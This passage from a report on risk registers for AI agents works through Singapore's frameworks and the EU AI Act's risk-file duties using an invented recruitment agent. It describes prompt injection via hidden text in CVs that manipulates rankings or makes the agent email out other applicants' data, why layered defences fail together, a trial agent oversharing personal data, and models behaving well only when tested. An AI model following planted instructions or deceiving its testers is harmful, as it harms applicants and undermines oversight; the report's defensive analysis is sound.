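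IMDA is nearly as brief on acceptance as Khoo and colleagues. It says organisations should decide whether the residual risk is tolerable and can be accepted. One of its case studies, on the automation company Dayos, comes closer to a usable rule. Dayos scored each type of IT request by how bad a mistake would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent handles password resets and similar requests alone (60% of tickets), needs an engineer's approval for another 30%, and doesn't touch the remaining 10%, which include security changes. These tiers work as acceptance criteria because Dayos fixed them before the agent went live.

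The third document has even less formal status, and its contributors call their findings exploratory. It is a companion report on agents, published in July 2026 alongside an international consensus on AI safety research that followed a scientific meeting in Singapore. The contributors set out ten principles, such as least privilege and human oversight, and divide the work on them among model developers, agent developers, deployers and cloud platforms. That division is probably the most useful part for someone filling in a register, since it helps them fill in the owner column when several companies share one agent.

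### A register for a recruitment agent

Suppose a company has an agent that reads job applications, ranks the candidates, emails them and books interviews. EU law classes such systems as high-risk. A recruiter chooses the shortlist, as at X0PA, a recruitment software company in IMDA's case studies. In ARC's terms, the agent can plan, converse, send official communications, use outside software and manage files. The December register has 33 entries for an agent like this, 18 that are general and 15 that come from its capabilities.

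None of the 33 is specifically about ranking people unfairly, arguably the most obvious risk of a recruitment agent. ARC's list of harms includes biased decisions, and IMDA mentions hiring as an example, but no entry in the draft register connects them to an agent's judgement of a person. A team should find this risk if it goes through the combinations of element, failure and harm, but would miss it if it only copied the 46 entries. That is a reason to learn ARC's method and treat its list as a starting point.

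All ratings, test results and volumes below are invented for illustration. The agent handles 2,000 applications a month, 20 of which contain hidden instructions. It sends 1,500 emails and books 300 interviews. The company's cut-off is 3 for both impact and likelihood.

| Row | Risk | Element | Failure | Harm | Impact | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hidden text in a CV lifts its author to the top of the ranking | File and data management | Outside manipulation | Misrepresentation | 3 | 5 |
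| 2 | The agent ranks people with career breaks too low | Model | Agent fails unaided | Biased decisions | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | An email promises a salary nobody approved | Official communication | Agent fails unaided | Misrepresentation | 3 | 4 |
| 4 | A calendar fault puts interviews at the wrong hour | Tools | Tool breaks | Service disruption | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | Hidden text in a CV causes the agent to email out other applicants' details | File and data management, plus official communication | Outside manipulation | Data breach | 5 | 3 |

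The second half of the register records what the company did about each risk. ARC's five-point scales don't assign frequencies to their levels, so the residual risk column uses counts.

| Row | Controls | Test evidence | Residual risk | Owner | Decision | Review trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A filter for hidden instructions; a separate model that copies set fields out of each CV | 20 of 500 hostile CVs got past both | 0.8 a month | Recruitment systems manager | Head of recruitment accepts until 31 March | A real case; a new filter or model |
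| 2 | The copied fields give total experience without dates | In 12 of 400 matched pairs, the CV with a break still ranked lower, down from 48 | 6 people a month, if 200 applicants have breaks | Head of recruitment | HR director refuses; recruiters read these applications themselves until the rate is below 1% | A new model; a repeat test |
| 3 | Fixed templates; a recruiter approves any other wording | 2 wrong promises in 1,000 emails, down from 30 | 3 a month | Recruitment operations manager | Head of recruitment accepts until 31 March | A complaint; a new template |
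| 4 | The candidate confirms the local time | 3 wrong times in 600 bookings, down from 18 | 1.5 a month | Recruitment operations manager | Head of recruitment accepts until 30 June | A new calendar supplier |
| 5 | Each CV gets its own session, which cannot open any other application | No leaks in 500 attacks, down from 35 | Under 1.5 a year, with 95% confidence | Head of IT security | Chief operating officer accepts until 31 March | Any leak; a new data source or email permission |

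The matched pairs in row 2 are applications identical except for a career break. The HR director's refusal is also part of the record because it shows why recruiters are reading some applications by hand and when they can stop.

Row 5 shows a weakness in ARC's cut-off. It has the maximum impact of 5 but a likelihood of only 3, so the research agent's cut-off of 3 for impact and 4 for likelihood would remove it while keeping the unapproved salaries in row 3. Multiplying the two scores would rank row 5 higher, at 15 compared with 12 for row 3. A company using ARC should probably keep every risk with an impact of 5, whatever its likelihood.

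### The risk that needs two capabilities

The leak in row 5 can happen only if the agent can both read strangers' documents and send email. Reading the documents exposes it to instructions planted by a job applicant, and sending email lets it pass applications to an outsider.

Khoo and colleagues name this kind of risk as a common source of residual risk. But their register is poorly suited to recording it, because each entry starts from a single element. The register lists injection through files and exposure of sensitive data separately, so the team has to connect the two itself.

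One way to do so is to go through the capabilities in pairs. The recruitment agent has 5 capabilities, which make 10 pairs (n capabilities make n(n − 1)/2 pairs), and someone could review these in an afternoon. An agent with all 13 capabilities would have 78. IMDA recommends taint tracing, which means mapping every route that untrusted data can take through the system. For the recruitment agent, someone would follow the text of a stranger's CV into the agent's context and out through the email tool. This is more thorough than listing pairs and also finds chains of three or four steps. Khoo and colleagues consider this sort of threat modelling too complex for developers without security training, and they are probably right about many teams. For an agent that holds thousands of people's personal details, it seems worth bringing in someone with that training.

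The mapping also helps with choosing the control. For row 5, giving each CV its own session works better than letting the agent write only to the address on the application it is handling. The attacker is the applicant, so the stolen details would go to that address, whereas a separate session contains nothing else to steal. Ordinary code can then sort the scores into a ranking. IMDA prefers limits of this kind, which the system enforces, to instructions about how the model should behave.

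### When two controls count as one

Row 1 has two controls, a filter and a separate model that copies out set fields. In tests on 500 hostile CVs, each control alone missed 50, or 10%. If their failures were independent, both would miss the same 5 CVs, or 1% (0.1 × 0.1). In the tests, both missed the same 20, or 4%.

The general rule is

P(both fail) = P(first fails) × P(second fails, given that the first failed).

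The second factor is 10% only if hostile CVs that get past the filter are as likely as any others to get past the second control. In these tests, 20 of the 50 CVs that got past the filter also got past the second control, so the factor was 40% and the combined miss rate was 4%. If every CV that got past one control also got past the other, the factor would be 100% and the combined miss rate would be 10%, the same as with only one control. With 20 hostile CVs a month, combined miss rates of 1%, 4% and 10% would mean roughly 2, 10 and 24 successful manipulations a year.

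Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, give three reasons why layers fail together. The same input tends to fool two layers built on the same family of models. Two layers may both be unable to parse text in the same language, such as transliterated Telugu. An attack can also cross the boundary between two models that the designer meant to keep apart.

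The third reason applies to row 1. The field-copying model follows a pattern that the programmer Simon Willison proposed in 2023, in which one model reads untrusted documents but has no permissions, and passes a structured summary to a second model that has them. This protects the second model as long as the summary can't carry instructions. Unlike a field for "years of experience", which can hold little except a number, a field for "personal statement" can hold almost anything, including an order to the ranking model.

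A layer also can't stop an attack that doesn't pass through it. Darapaneni and colleagues simulate this with assumed detection rates. When someone types a malicious instruction straight into the system, three layers that stop 60%, 70% and 50% of such attempts let 6% through. When the instruction is hidden in a document that the system retrieves, the model alone lets 80% through. A filter on the user's input lowers this only to 76%, because the document doesn't pass through that filter. An output filter lowers it further to 42%, and separating the two models lowers it to 4.2%. The simulation multiplies the assumed rates as if they were independent, so its results illustrate how layers work but don't predict how any real system will perform.

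In the same simulation, the input and output filters also block 4.9% of legitimate requests. At that rate, the recruitment agent would turn away nearly 100 genuine applications a month. Darapaneni and colleagues expect multilingual filters to make more of these mistakes. The control for row 1 could therefore create a new version of the risk in row 2 by disadvantaging people who write in certain languages. The register needs a figure for wrongly blocked applications next to the figure for missed attacks.

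A human reviewer is a more independent control than a second model, but only if the person looks at something the attack hasn't affected. The model may already have followed the hidden text when it wrote its reasons for a ranking, so a recruiter has a better chance of noticing a mismatch with the score by opening the CV than by reading those reasons. IMDA also warns that people come to over-trust a system that usually works, and suggests tracking how often reviewers overrule it and how long they take. If recruiters approve every shortlist in ten seconds, the register should list their review as a weak control.

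Khoo and colleagues list controls one by one, which doesn't show whether six controls are much better than three. Only a joint test can show that, so teams should attack the controls together and enter the joint result in the register.

### What the frameworks leave out

Khoo and colleagues acknowledge that the main weakness of their controls is that filters trained on past attacks may fail on new ones. They also doubt that any list of controls could neutralise every threat. The 4% in row 1 therefore applies only to last quarter's attacks, which is why a single real case reopens that row.

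The companion report has a different gap, because its table of ten hazards has no row for an agent whose model came out of training with the wrong goals. The closest entry covers behaviour that drifts while the agent is running, which can include a shift in its goals. The report deliberately leaves out risks inherited from the underlying model unless using it as an agent makes them worse, and it doesn't claim that the list is complete. Still, someone who builds a register from those ten hazards could test carefully for drift without ever checking whether the agent's goals were right to begin with.

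ARC includes this risk as "insufficient alignment of LLM behaviour". The recommended controls include comparing several models before deployment, requiring human approval of high-impact actions, logging, and alerts when behaviour passes set thresholds. These controls are reasonable for a model that misunderstands company policy, but they would be much weaker against one that behaves well whenever it can tell that someone is testing it. In the research-agent example, Khoo and colleagues score the risk 2 for impact and 1 for likelihood because the task is narrow and a person checks the output, but those reasons would not apply to an agent with broad permissions.

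### Evidence of use

There is little evidence yet that ARC reduces harm. Khoo and colleagues state that they haven't evaluated it empirically, and both of their worked examples are hypothetical. GovTech's *What is Responsible AI?* (2025) describes ARC as the agency's practical answer to the risks of agents. It mentions agents being tested for policy research and routine cybersecurity threat-hunting, but gives no results from applying ARC to them.

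The most detailed account from inside GovTech is IMDA's case study of coding assistants. In October 2025, after extensive tests, GovTech gave two assistants to its own employees, without access to critical systems or outside tool connections. Red-teamers then tested the controls for a second phase. That phase, which was starting when IMDA published version 1.5, extends the assistants to other agencies and later to contractors. GovTech learned in the first phase that constant approval requests wore people out, so it let users run some commands in isolated environments without them. IMDA doesn't say whether ARC's register guided any of this work, and it reports no failure rates.

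A separate government trial with Google produced findings that could go directly into a register. The testers had an agent fill in applications for social assistance to see whether it would leave out personal details that the form didn't need. In a significant number of cases it included them, sometimes because it treated sharing all the information it had as a requirement. In another test, instructions planted in a third-party chatbot's replies sometimes sent the agent to arbitrary web addresses.

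There is less public evidence on recruitment agents. X0PA reports that it trains recruiters to watch for candidates with unusual career paths, whom its agents may misread. Workday, which uses a recruiting agent in its own hiring, tells users that the agent can't make hiring decisions and has it explain each recommendation. Both companies are describing their own safeguards, and neither gives an error rate, so a buyer would have to run the matched pairs itself to fill in the evidence column of row 2.

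## The EU AI Act: the risk file for a high-risk agent

Singapore's framework is voluntary, but the EU's AI Act will legally require the provider of the same recruitment agent to assess its risks in writing, and regulators will be able to demand the assessment. Much of the register would carry over, but the file covers only harm to people's health, safety and fundamental rights, not a company's own losses. The accounts agent needs no such file, even if it loses $24,000 a year, because paying suppliers isn't one of the Act's high-risk uses.

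### When an agent is high-risk

The Act has no category for agents, so an agent becomes high-risk in the same way as any other system, through its intended purpose. Some systems qualify because they are, or are a safety component of, a product such as a lift or toy that must undergo outside assessment under EU product law. Others qualify because the provider intends them for a use listed in Annex III, which includes employment, education, credit scoring and law enforcement. *AI Act*, the European Commission's overview of the law, gives CV-sorting software as an example.

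The European Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) for comment on 19 May. The guidelines won't be binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but national regulators will probably follow them. Simon, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) note in *AI Act Update* that the draft defines recruitment broadly enough to include writing job descriptions and scoring CVs, even if a human recruiter makes the final decision. The law firm Arthur Cox explains that a person's involvement doesn't change the system's purpose, and that the Act already requires human oversight of high-risk systems.

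The Act exempts some systems in the listed areas if they pose no significant risk, for example because they don't materially influence a decision. A provider that relies on this exemption must still document its assessment. The exemption never covers a system that profiles people, and ranking applicants on their work history almost certainly counts as profiling.

General-purpose agents are harder to classify. Suppose a vendor advertises an office agent for "any task in your inbox". Because this presents the agent as broadly useful, its intended purpose under the draft includes high-risk uses unless the vendor consistently excludes them. Banning recruitment in the terms of service wouldn't be enough if the vendor's demonstration video showed the agent shortlisting candidates. Almost any agent that can read documents can sort CVs, so many vendors will have to either exclude the listed uses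 in all their materials or write a risk file that covers them.

Splitting the agent into parts doesn't avoid the rules either. Arthur Cox reports that the draft treats several linked systems as one if their combined output materially influences a decision about a person, and that this also applies to agents that coordinate their actions. The separate model that copies fields from each CV would therefore belong in the recruitment agent's file, even though it never ranks anyone.

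The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026) reported that the Commission planned to adopt final guidelines by the end of 2026. No final version seems to have appeared by early December.

### The 2026 delay

The high-risk rules were due to apply to the listed uses from 2 August 2026 and to regulated products a year later. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect on 27 July, moved those dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Lawmakers attributed the delay to late standards, late guidance and slow progress in setting up national authorities. Duball (2026), in *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*, reports that the classification guidelines had been due on 2 February and that more than 110 EU-based businesses had lobbied for a two-year pause.

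The amended Act also has a grace period, which may matter more for agents than the delay. If a provider puts a system on the market before the new date, the high-risk rules apply only once the system's design changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes. A recruitment agent launched in November 2027 could run for years without a risk file if its design stayed the same. But its provider will probably replace the model or add a tool within months, and either might count as a significant change. The grace period therefore gives the provider a reason to put off improvements, including safety improvements.

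### Who has to write the file

The provider has this duty, and a company that builds an agent for its own use is a provider as well as a deployer. The company with the recruitment register therefore needs a risk file even if it never sells the agent. For the rest of this section, suppose that it also licenses the agent to 40 other employers.

Many companies will instead take a general office agent and configure it to screen applicants. Under Article 25 of the Act, anyone who changes a system's purpose in a way that makes it high-risk becomes its provider. The original vendor must then cooperate, which under the European Union's amended text includes supplying technical documentation, disclosing known limitations and failure modes, and giving access for testing. Vendors that do not cooperate risk a fine.

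This duty does not apply if the vendor has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. Vendors will probably use this exemption often. A company that ignores such a restriction would have to assess an agent it can't fully inspect, without the vendor's list of known failures. A company can avoid this by checking the vendor's terms before it builds.

### The steps of Article 9

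*Article 9*, in the European Commission's current text, requires the provider to repeat the risk management process throughout the system's life. The process starts with the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights when people use the system as intended.

Two rows of the recruitment register clearly belong here. Ranking people with career breaks too low (row 2) can amount to sex discrimination, because women take more such breaks, and leaking other applicants' details (row 5) violates their right to data protection. The other three rows are less certain. Hidden text that lifts its author up the ranking (row 1) denies honest applicants a fair chance, and a wrong interview time (row 4) may make someone miss out on a job. An unapproved salary promise (row 3) is mostly a commercial problem for the employer, though it would also harm an applicant who resigned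 from another job because of it. A cautious provider would include all five and explain which right each one affects.

The provider must also consider whether the system is likely to harm people under 18 or other vulnerable groups. This matters for a recruitment agent if any of the 40 employers takes on 16-year-old apprentices.

Next, the provider estimates and evaluates the risks from both intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse. It must also evaluate any other risks that monitoring reveals after launch. If complaints show that the agent ranks foreign degrees too low, that risk needs its own entry, even though nobody foresaw it during development. The 40 employers will hold most of the evidence, so the provider's contracts should require them to share it.

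The provider then adopts measures against the risks. The safer reading of Article 9 is that these measures should address risks from both intended use and misuse. The article's list of steps ties the measures to risks found under intended use, which could suggest that a provider has to evaluate the risks of misuse but not reduce them. However, a later paragraph calls for reducing all the risks that the provider has identified and evaluated, and Recital 65, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, also calls for measures that take account of misuse.

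Article 9 covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or adequate technical information. This limit excludes few risks, because a warning to the deployer counts as technical information. It probably does exclude the risk that a recruiter ignores the agent's ranking and rejects older applicants out of prejudice.

### Misuse by people and by other systems

The Act defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use outside the intended purpose that may result from "reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems ...". CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), a draft European standard, repeats this definition almost word for word. Its notes add that misuse can be intentional or unintentional and that the behaviour of every relevant type of user counts.

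The human part of foreseeable misuse, which Recital 65 describes as "readily predictable human behaviour", is fairly easy to apply. Some recruiters will open only the top ten CVs and treat the rest as rejected. Sooner or later, a manager will ask the agent to choose people for redundancy because it already ranks people. Providers don't have to retrain the system specifically to deal with misuse, though the recital encourages them to consider it. Blocking uploads of staff records might be enough for the redundancy case.

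The reference to other systems matters much more for an agent than for a spam filter. An applicant's agent might submit 300 versions of the same CV, or answer an interview invitation by negotiating over pay until the recruitment agent promises a salary. A customer might connect the recruitment agent to a payroll agent that treats the top-ranked candidate as hired. None of this requires anyone to misuse a system in the ordinary sense.

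The provider can't test its agent with every system it might interact with, but it can list the kinds of system that each tool can reach, test the agent with a few of each, and record which kinds it didn't test. The map of data routes that IMDA recommends would supply most of the list of kinds.

An applicant who hides instructions in a CV could be seen as either misusing the agent or attacking it, since the recruiter is using it as intended. The distinction makes little practical difference, because Article 15 of the Act separately requires high-risk systems to resist outsiders who try to manipulate them.

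### Design, control, then information

Under Article 9, the provider must first eliminate or reduce each risk through design as far as technically feasible, even if a warning would be cheaper. It must then add controls, where appropriate, for risks it can't eliminate. Finally, it must give deployers the information they need and, where appropriate, training.

For the career-break risk, the design measure is to give the ranking model each applicant's total experience without dates. The control is that recruiters themselves read applications from people with career breaks. The information given to the 40 other employers is that the agent still ranks people with breaks too low in about 3% of comparisons, so their recruiters also need to read these applications.

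"Technically feasible" sets a demanding standard for agents, because removing a permission is nearly always feasible. The provider could eliminate the leak in row 5 by removing the agent's permission to send email. But the agent's intended purpose includes writing to applicants, and Article 9 allows a provider to reduce a risk where it doesn't eliminate it. Giving each CV its own session is therefore a reasonable design measure. This argument depends on how the provider worded the intended purpose. If the provider had described an agent that ranks applicants and drafts emails for a recruiter to send, the sending permission would be hard to justify.

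The provider must also consider how its measures affect one another. For example, the filter for hidden instructions may block genuine applications in some languages. Under Recital 65, the provider should document and explain its choices, so the file should also record rejected options, such as removing email, and the reasons for rejecting them. A regulator can judge that reasoning much more easily than a bare list of controls.

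When choosing the measures, the provider must also consider the knowledge, experience and training it can expect of a deployer. An employer with a trained recruitment team may understand a 3% error rate in matched pairs, but the owner of a small restaurant may need a plain instruction to read every application that shows a career break.

(Article 9 also requires the provider to judge the remaining risk acceptable, both for each hazard and for the system overall. The next section deals with what that means.)

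### Testing against thresholds

The provider must test the system before launch, using metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" it has set in advance. It may also test the system in real-world conditions under separate rules.

The threshold needs more detail than a percentage. The HR director's condition for row 2 was a rate of unfair rankings below 1%. Three unfair rankings in a test of 400 matched pairs would be 0.75%, which is below that limit, but an agent with a true rate of 1.5% would have 3 or fewer about 15% of the time. Showing with 95% confidence that the true rate is below 1% would require no unfair rankings in the 400 pairs.

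The provider should therefore write down the number of pairs, the confidence level and the pass mark before the test, so that someone who wants to launch can't choose them afterwards. Article 9 leaves these choices to the provider, as long as the thresholds suit the intended purpose.

### What goes into the file

Article 11 requires technical documentation that shows how the system complies with the Act. The provider must complete it before launch and keep it up to date. Annex IV lists the minimum contents, which include the risk assessment. The entries below use the invented recruitment agent as an example, with some new details.

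| Annex IV item | Entry for the recruitment agent |
|---|---|
| Intended purpose, version and connections to other systems | Ranks applicants, writes to them and books interviews; version 4.2; connects to email, calendars and the applicant database |
| How the provider built it, including third-party parts | A licensed language model, a filter for hidden instructions, a field-copying model, and ordinary code that sorts the scores |
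| Human oversight | A recruiter opens the CVs and chooses the shortlist |
| Planned changes | Up to four model updates a year, each after a full repeat of the tests |
| Tests, with reports that the responsible people date and sign | 500 hostile CVs, 400 matched pairs, 1,000 emails, 600 bookings and 500 attempted leaks |
| Limitations, accuracy for particular groups and foreseeable side effects | Ranks the CV with a career break too low in 12 of 400 pairs |
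| Risk management system | The five rows, the right each one affects, and the reasons for each measure |
| Changes during the system's life | A dated list of new models, tools and permissions |
| Harmonised standards, or the provider's own solutions | The provider's own method, since it has no harmonised standard to follow |
| Declaration of conformity | A signed statement that the agent meets the Act's requirements |
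| Monitoring plan | Matched pairs every month, plus complaints from applicants and employers |

Annex IV requires signatures on test reports, and an officer of the company signs the declaration of conformity for the whole system, but the Act does not require anyone to sign for an individual risk. The register's column for the acceptance decision is therefore stricter than the Act, and it is worth keeping.

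Smaller companies may use a simplified form, which the Commission still has to produce. The Commission must also give providers guidance on the monitoring plan, including a voluntary template, by 2 September 2027.

For most listed uses, including recruitment, the provider assesses its own compliance, and no outside body has to read the file before launch. Within Annex III, only biometric systems may need an outside assessor. After launch, a national market surveillance authority can ask for the file, and an equality body can obtain it through that authority if its work requires it. If one company develops both the agent and the underlying model, the Commission's AI Office usually supervises the agent instead. (That office also enforces the separate duties on providers of general-purpose models.)

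A provider could launch a badly documented agent without anyone noticing for some time. The file has the most influence before launch if the provider's staff use it to make decisions. Discovering an incomplete file after an incident is bad for the provider but comes too late to protect the applicants.

### What the other employers receive

Article 13 entitles deployers to instructions for use, not the whole risk file. The instructions must cover the system's intended purpose, its tested accuracy and security, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could create a risk. Where appropriate, they must also give the system's performance for particular groups of people. They must explain planned changes, human oversight measures, the maintenance the system needs, and how to collect and read its logs.

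For the recruitment agent, the instructions should include the 12 in 400 figure and state that 20 of 500 hostile CVs got past both controls. They should also warn against using the agent for redundancies or connecting it to payroll. The attack scripts can stay in the file, since publishing them would help applicants cheat.

This is much more than the single sentence the accounts agent's public document might contain. A deployer can use the figures to estimate its own exposure. If applicants' attacks resemble those in the test, a small employer that receives one hostile CV a month can expect about one successful manipulation every two years, and an employer that receives 100 a month can expect about four every month.

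### How long the records last

Under Article 18, the provider must keep the technical documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market or into service. The minimum for automatically generated logs is only six months, unless another law sets a different period.

That gap matters for agents because the log records which tools the agent called and what it read beforehand. If an applicant's discrimination claim reaches a regulator after two years, the provider will still have the signed test reports but may have deleted the only record of what the agent did. Keeping every log for ten years would create a privacy problem. A sensible compromise is to copy the logs of incidents and complaints into the file when they arise and delete the rest on schedule.

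### When a new tool reopens the assessment

A substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment, the procedure for checking that a system meets the Act's requirements. The Act defines a substantial modification as a change after launch that the provider didn't foresee or plan in the original assessment, and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the purpose the provider assessed. The definition covers the whole system, so a new permission can qualify even if the model stays the same.

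Switching to a new calendar supplier probably wouldn't be a substantial modification, as long as bookings still work. Letting the agent reject applicants without a recruiter probably would be, because it removes the human oversight described in the file. Adding a tool that searches applicants' social media probably would be too, because it gives the ranking a new source of personal data and a new way to discriminate. Replacing the model is harder to classify, but if the provider planned for model updates in the file and the new model passes the same tests, the provider has a good argument that the change isn't substantial.

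Planning changes in advance is therefore useful, but a plan shouldn't protect the provider if it is too vague for anyone to have assessed the change, as with "We may add tools from time to time." A provider could instead write "We may replace the model, provided that it passes these five tests at these thresholds," which is specific enough to assess in advance.

Deployers also need to watch for this, because the European Commission warns in its draft guidelines that a deployer who substantially modifies a high-risk system may take on the provider's duties. One of the 40 employers could do so by connecting the social-media tool on its own, perhaps quickly and without legal advice. The provider can reduce this risk by listing the permitted connections in the instructions and blocking all others.

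The provider still has to keep the risk assessment up to date when a change falls below the legal threshold. Even after the switch to the new calendar supplier, the provider must repeat the booking test, as the register's review trigger already requires.

### The missing standard and guidance

Providers were supposed to have a harmonised standard to follow. European standards bodies write these technical standards at the Commission's request, and companies can use them to show that they comply with a law. According to the European Ombudsman, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two private standards organisations, for AI standards in May 2023. The risk management standard, prEN 18228, was still a draft in May 2026.

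The draft standard borrows heavily from the medical-device standard, including its definition of a risk management file. Its contents follow a similar order, from hazards to controls to the evaluation of overall residual risk, and it adds an annex on fundamental rights. CEN-CENELEC state that the standard isn't meant for managing the risks an organisation itself faces, so a company can't simply submit its enterprise risk register as the risk management file.

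National standards bodies have set different comment periods for the draft. SFS's consultation notice, *prEN 18228* (2026), gives Finland's as 10 May to 9 July. Germany's ran from 11 September to 11 November, according to DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026), which lists the draft at €173.40 or more.

To save time, the standards bodies decided in 2025 that some AI standards could skip the final formal vote if the earlier consultation went well. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes this as exceptional and temporary. When they skip the vote, they will leave reviewers' comments for the next version. If the risk standard skips the vote, providers could get it sooner, but with flaws that reviewers have already pointed out.

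A published standard gives providers a legal presumption of compliance only once the EU's Official Journal lists it. A related standard on quality management had passed its formal approval stage by June 2026, yet iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) still lists it as "Not Harmonized". Providers can comply without a harmonised standard, but they have to justify their own method.

The Commission has also not yet published its guidelines on how to meet the high-risk requirements. The May draft covers only classification. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on who is responsible when several companies contribute to one system. For regulated products, it must explain by 1 August 2027 how to combine the Act with existing product rules. A provider starting its file now should expect to revise it, but the work of identifying hazards and the tests will be useful whatever the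 guidelines contain.

A non-governmental organisation complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions, that the Commission had done too little to make the process by which private bodies write these standards transparent, inclusive and accountable. The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, found no maladministration in her decision of 25 November 2026. In *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she accepts that the Commission reviews the substance of standards before approving them and is working to involve civil society more. She still encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more openness. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) made this request public two days after the decision.

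Her request seems reasonable. The standard will shape how companies assess discrimination by a recruitment agent. Job applicants have the most at stake, but they are unlikely to sit on a technical committee or pay €173 to read a draft.

### The deployer's own assessment

A provider can't fully know how each customer will use its system. Article 27 therefore requires some deployers to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before using a high-risk system. The duty covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and deployers that use AI for credit scoring or pricing life and health insurance.

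Most private employers are therefore exempt. If a city council and a supermarket chain license the same recruitment agent, only the council has to assess the agent's effect on applicants' rights, even though the supermarket may well screen far more people. The supermarket will usually still have duties under data-protection law.

The council must describe how it will use the agent, for how long and how often, and which groups the agent is likely to affect. Drawing on the provider's instructions, it must also identify the specific risks of harm to those groups. It must explain its human oversight and what it will do if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. If the council received many applications from people returning to work after caring for relatives, the provider's 3% figure for career breaks would matter more to it than to an employer that mostly hires students.

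Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission published a draft template for this assessment in November 2026, with an explanatory notice on who must use it and when. The Commission is accepting feedback until 15 January 2027. Once the template is final, deployers must use it and send the results to the market surveillance authority. The duty to carry out the assessment starts on 2 December 2027. Deployers can refer to a data-protection assessment they have already done instead of repeating the same facts.

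The deployer must update the assessment if the relevant facts change while it is using the system. For the council, that could be a new group of applicants or a decision to let the agent book interviews without a recruiter's approval. Article 9 requires the provider to judge the remaining risk acceptable, but Article 27 doesn't require the same of the council. Under Article 27, the council could describe a serious risk to applicants accurately, send the form to the authority and start using the agent.

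## The EU AI Act: when remaining risk counts as acceptable

Article 9(5) requires providers to adopt measures that bring the residual risk of each hazard, and of the system overall, to a level "judged to be acceptable". It doesn't define an acceptable level or specify who decides, so a provider can follow every step of Article 9 and still not know whether it may launch its agent. In practice, the provider judges first because it runs the risk management system, but a regulator or court may disagree later.

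The judgement on overall risk can differ from the judgements on individual hazards. Suppose the recruitment agent had five independent hazards, each with a 10% chance of causing a serious incident in a year. The provider might accept each of them, but the chance of at least one serious incident would be 1 − 0.9^5, or about 41%. The hazards also cause different kinds of harm, such as a leaked CV or an unfair ranking, which the provider can't simply add together, so it has to explain in words why the overall risk is acceptable.

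### How the wording changed

The Commission proposed the Act in April 2021. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, settled its position in December 2022, and Parliament voted on its amendments in June 2023. EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, shows the Commission's and Parliament's versions side by side. The last column below comes from the Commission's current text.

| Point | Commission, 2021 | Parliament, 2023 | Final Act |
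|---|---|---|---|
| Which residual risk | "any" | "relevant" | "relevant" |
| The judgement | "judged acceptable" | "reasonably judged to be acceptable" | "judged to be acceptable" |
| Reduction through design | "as far as possible" | "as far as technically feasible" | "in as far as technically feasible" |
| Weighing measures against the system's benefits | Not mentioned | Part of the purpose of testing | Not mentioned |
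| Outside experts and stakeholders | Not mentioned | Involved in design "when relevant" | Not mentioned |
| Reasons for accepting the risk | Not mentioned | Provider gives them to the deployer | Not mentioned |

Parliament therefore won the change to "technically feasible" but lost "reasonably", the weighing of benefits and the duty to give deployers reasons.

*Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act* (Fraser and Bello y Villarino, 2023) explains that the Council wanted two limits on the whole article. Lawmakers dropped the one that would have confined it to the risks "most likely to occur", which would have excluded rare disasters. They kept the other, so the article in the final Act covers only risks that a provider can reasonably reduce.

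Read literally, Article 9 would not cover a risk that nobody could reasonably reduce, so the provider wouldn't have to judge that risk acceptable, however grave it was. This is an odd result, but few risks will be excluded this way. The word "reasonably" matters more because it gives anyone who wants costs to count a basis for that argument in the final text.

The negotiators seem to have found this uncontroversial. They provisionally agreed Articles 8 to 12 at meetings in July and October 2023, according to the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), a briefing for the member states' representatives. The twelve topics left for the final round that December included police use of AI and fines, but not acceptable risk.

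### The case against "as far as possible"

Fraser and Bello y Villarino, two legal scholars, argued that the Commission's original wording was unworkable. Their main evidence comes from medical devices, where EU law already required manufacturers to reduce risks "as far as possible". Under the international standard, this requirement left some room to consider cost. The Commission objected in 2010, and the European edition of the standard then ruled out economic considerations altogether.

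The organisations that certify devices responded that they no longer knew when a manufacturer should stop reducing risk. One trade article advised manufacturers who still wanted to consider costs to do so in a separate document. Fraser and Bello y Villarino expected the same from AI providers, who can always add another filter or test.

This evidence is fairly thin. It shows confusion and some bad advice, but not how many manufacturers hid their reasoning or whether patients were harmed. An incentive to hide it is plausible, though, because every company has a budget, and if the law forbids a company to mention its budget, its risk file will contain some other reason for not reducing risk further.

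The proposal also required providers to take account of the "state of the art". Fraser and Bello y Villarino found this close to circular, because it was unclear whether technical standards had to reflect the state of the art or would define it. In practice, the phrase might mean whatever large developers were already doing. They pointed to Google's reported decision in early 2023 to "recalibrate" the risk it would accept to avoid falling behind OpenAI. If large developers' practices set the legal standard, competition could loosen it without any decision by lawmakers.

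They proposed that providers weigh costs and benefits openly and err on the side of caution when uncertain. Regulators would make or guide the hardest judgements, the people affected would have a say, and civil society groups would receive funding to help write standards. Lawmakers adopted little of this in Article 9. The Council's presidency also suggested replacing a six-week consultation by public bodies in the deployer's impact assessment with a notice to the authority, and the final Act requires only the notice.

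Fraser and Bello y Villarino considered "as far as technically feasible" acceptable, provided that Parliament's other amendments softened the requirement. Lawmakers kept the phrase but dropped most of those amendments, so the final article may retain more of the original problem than it appears to.

### Three readings of the final text

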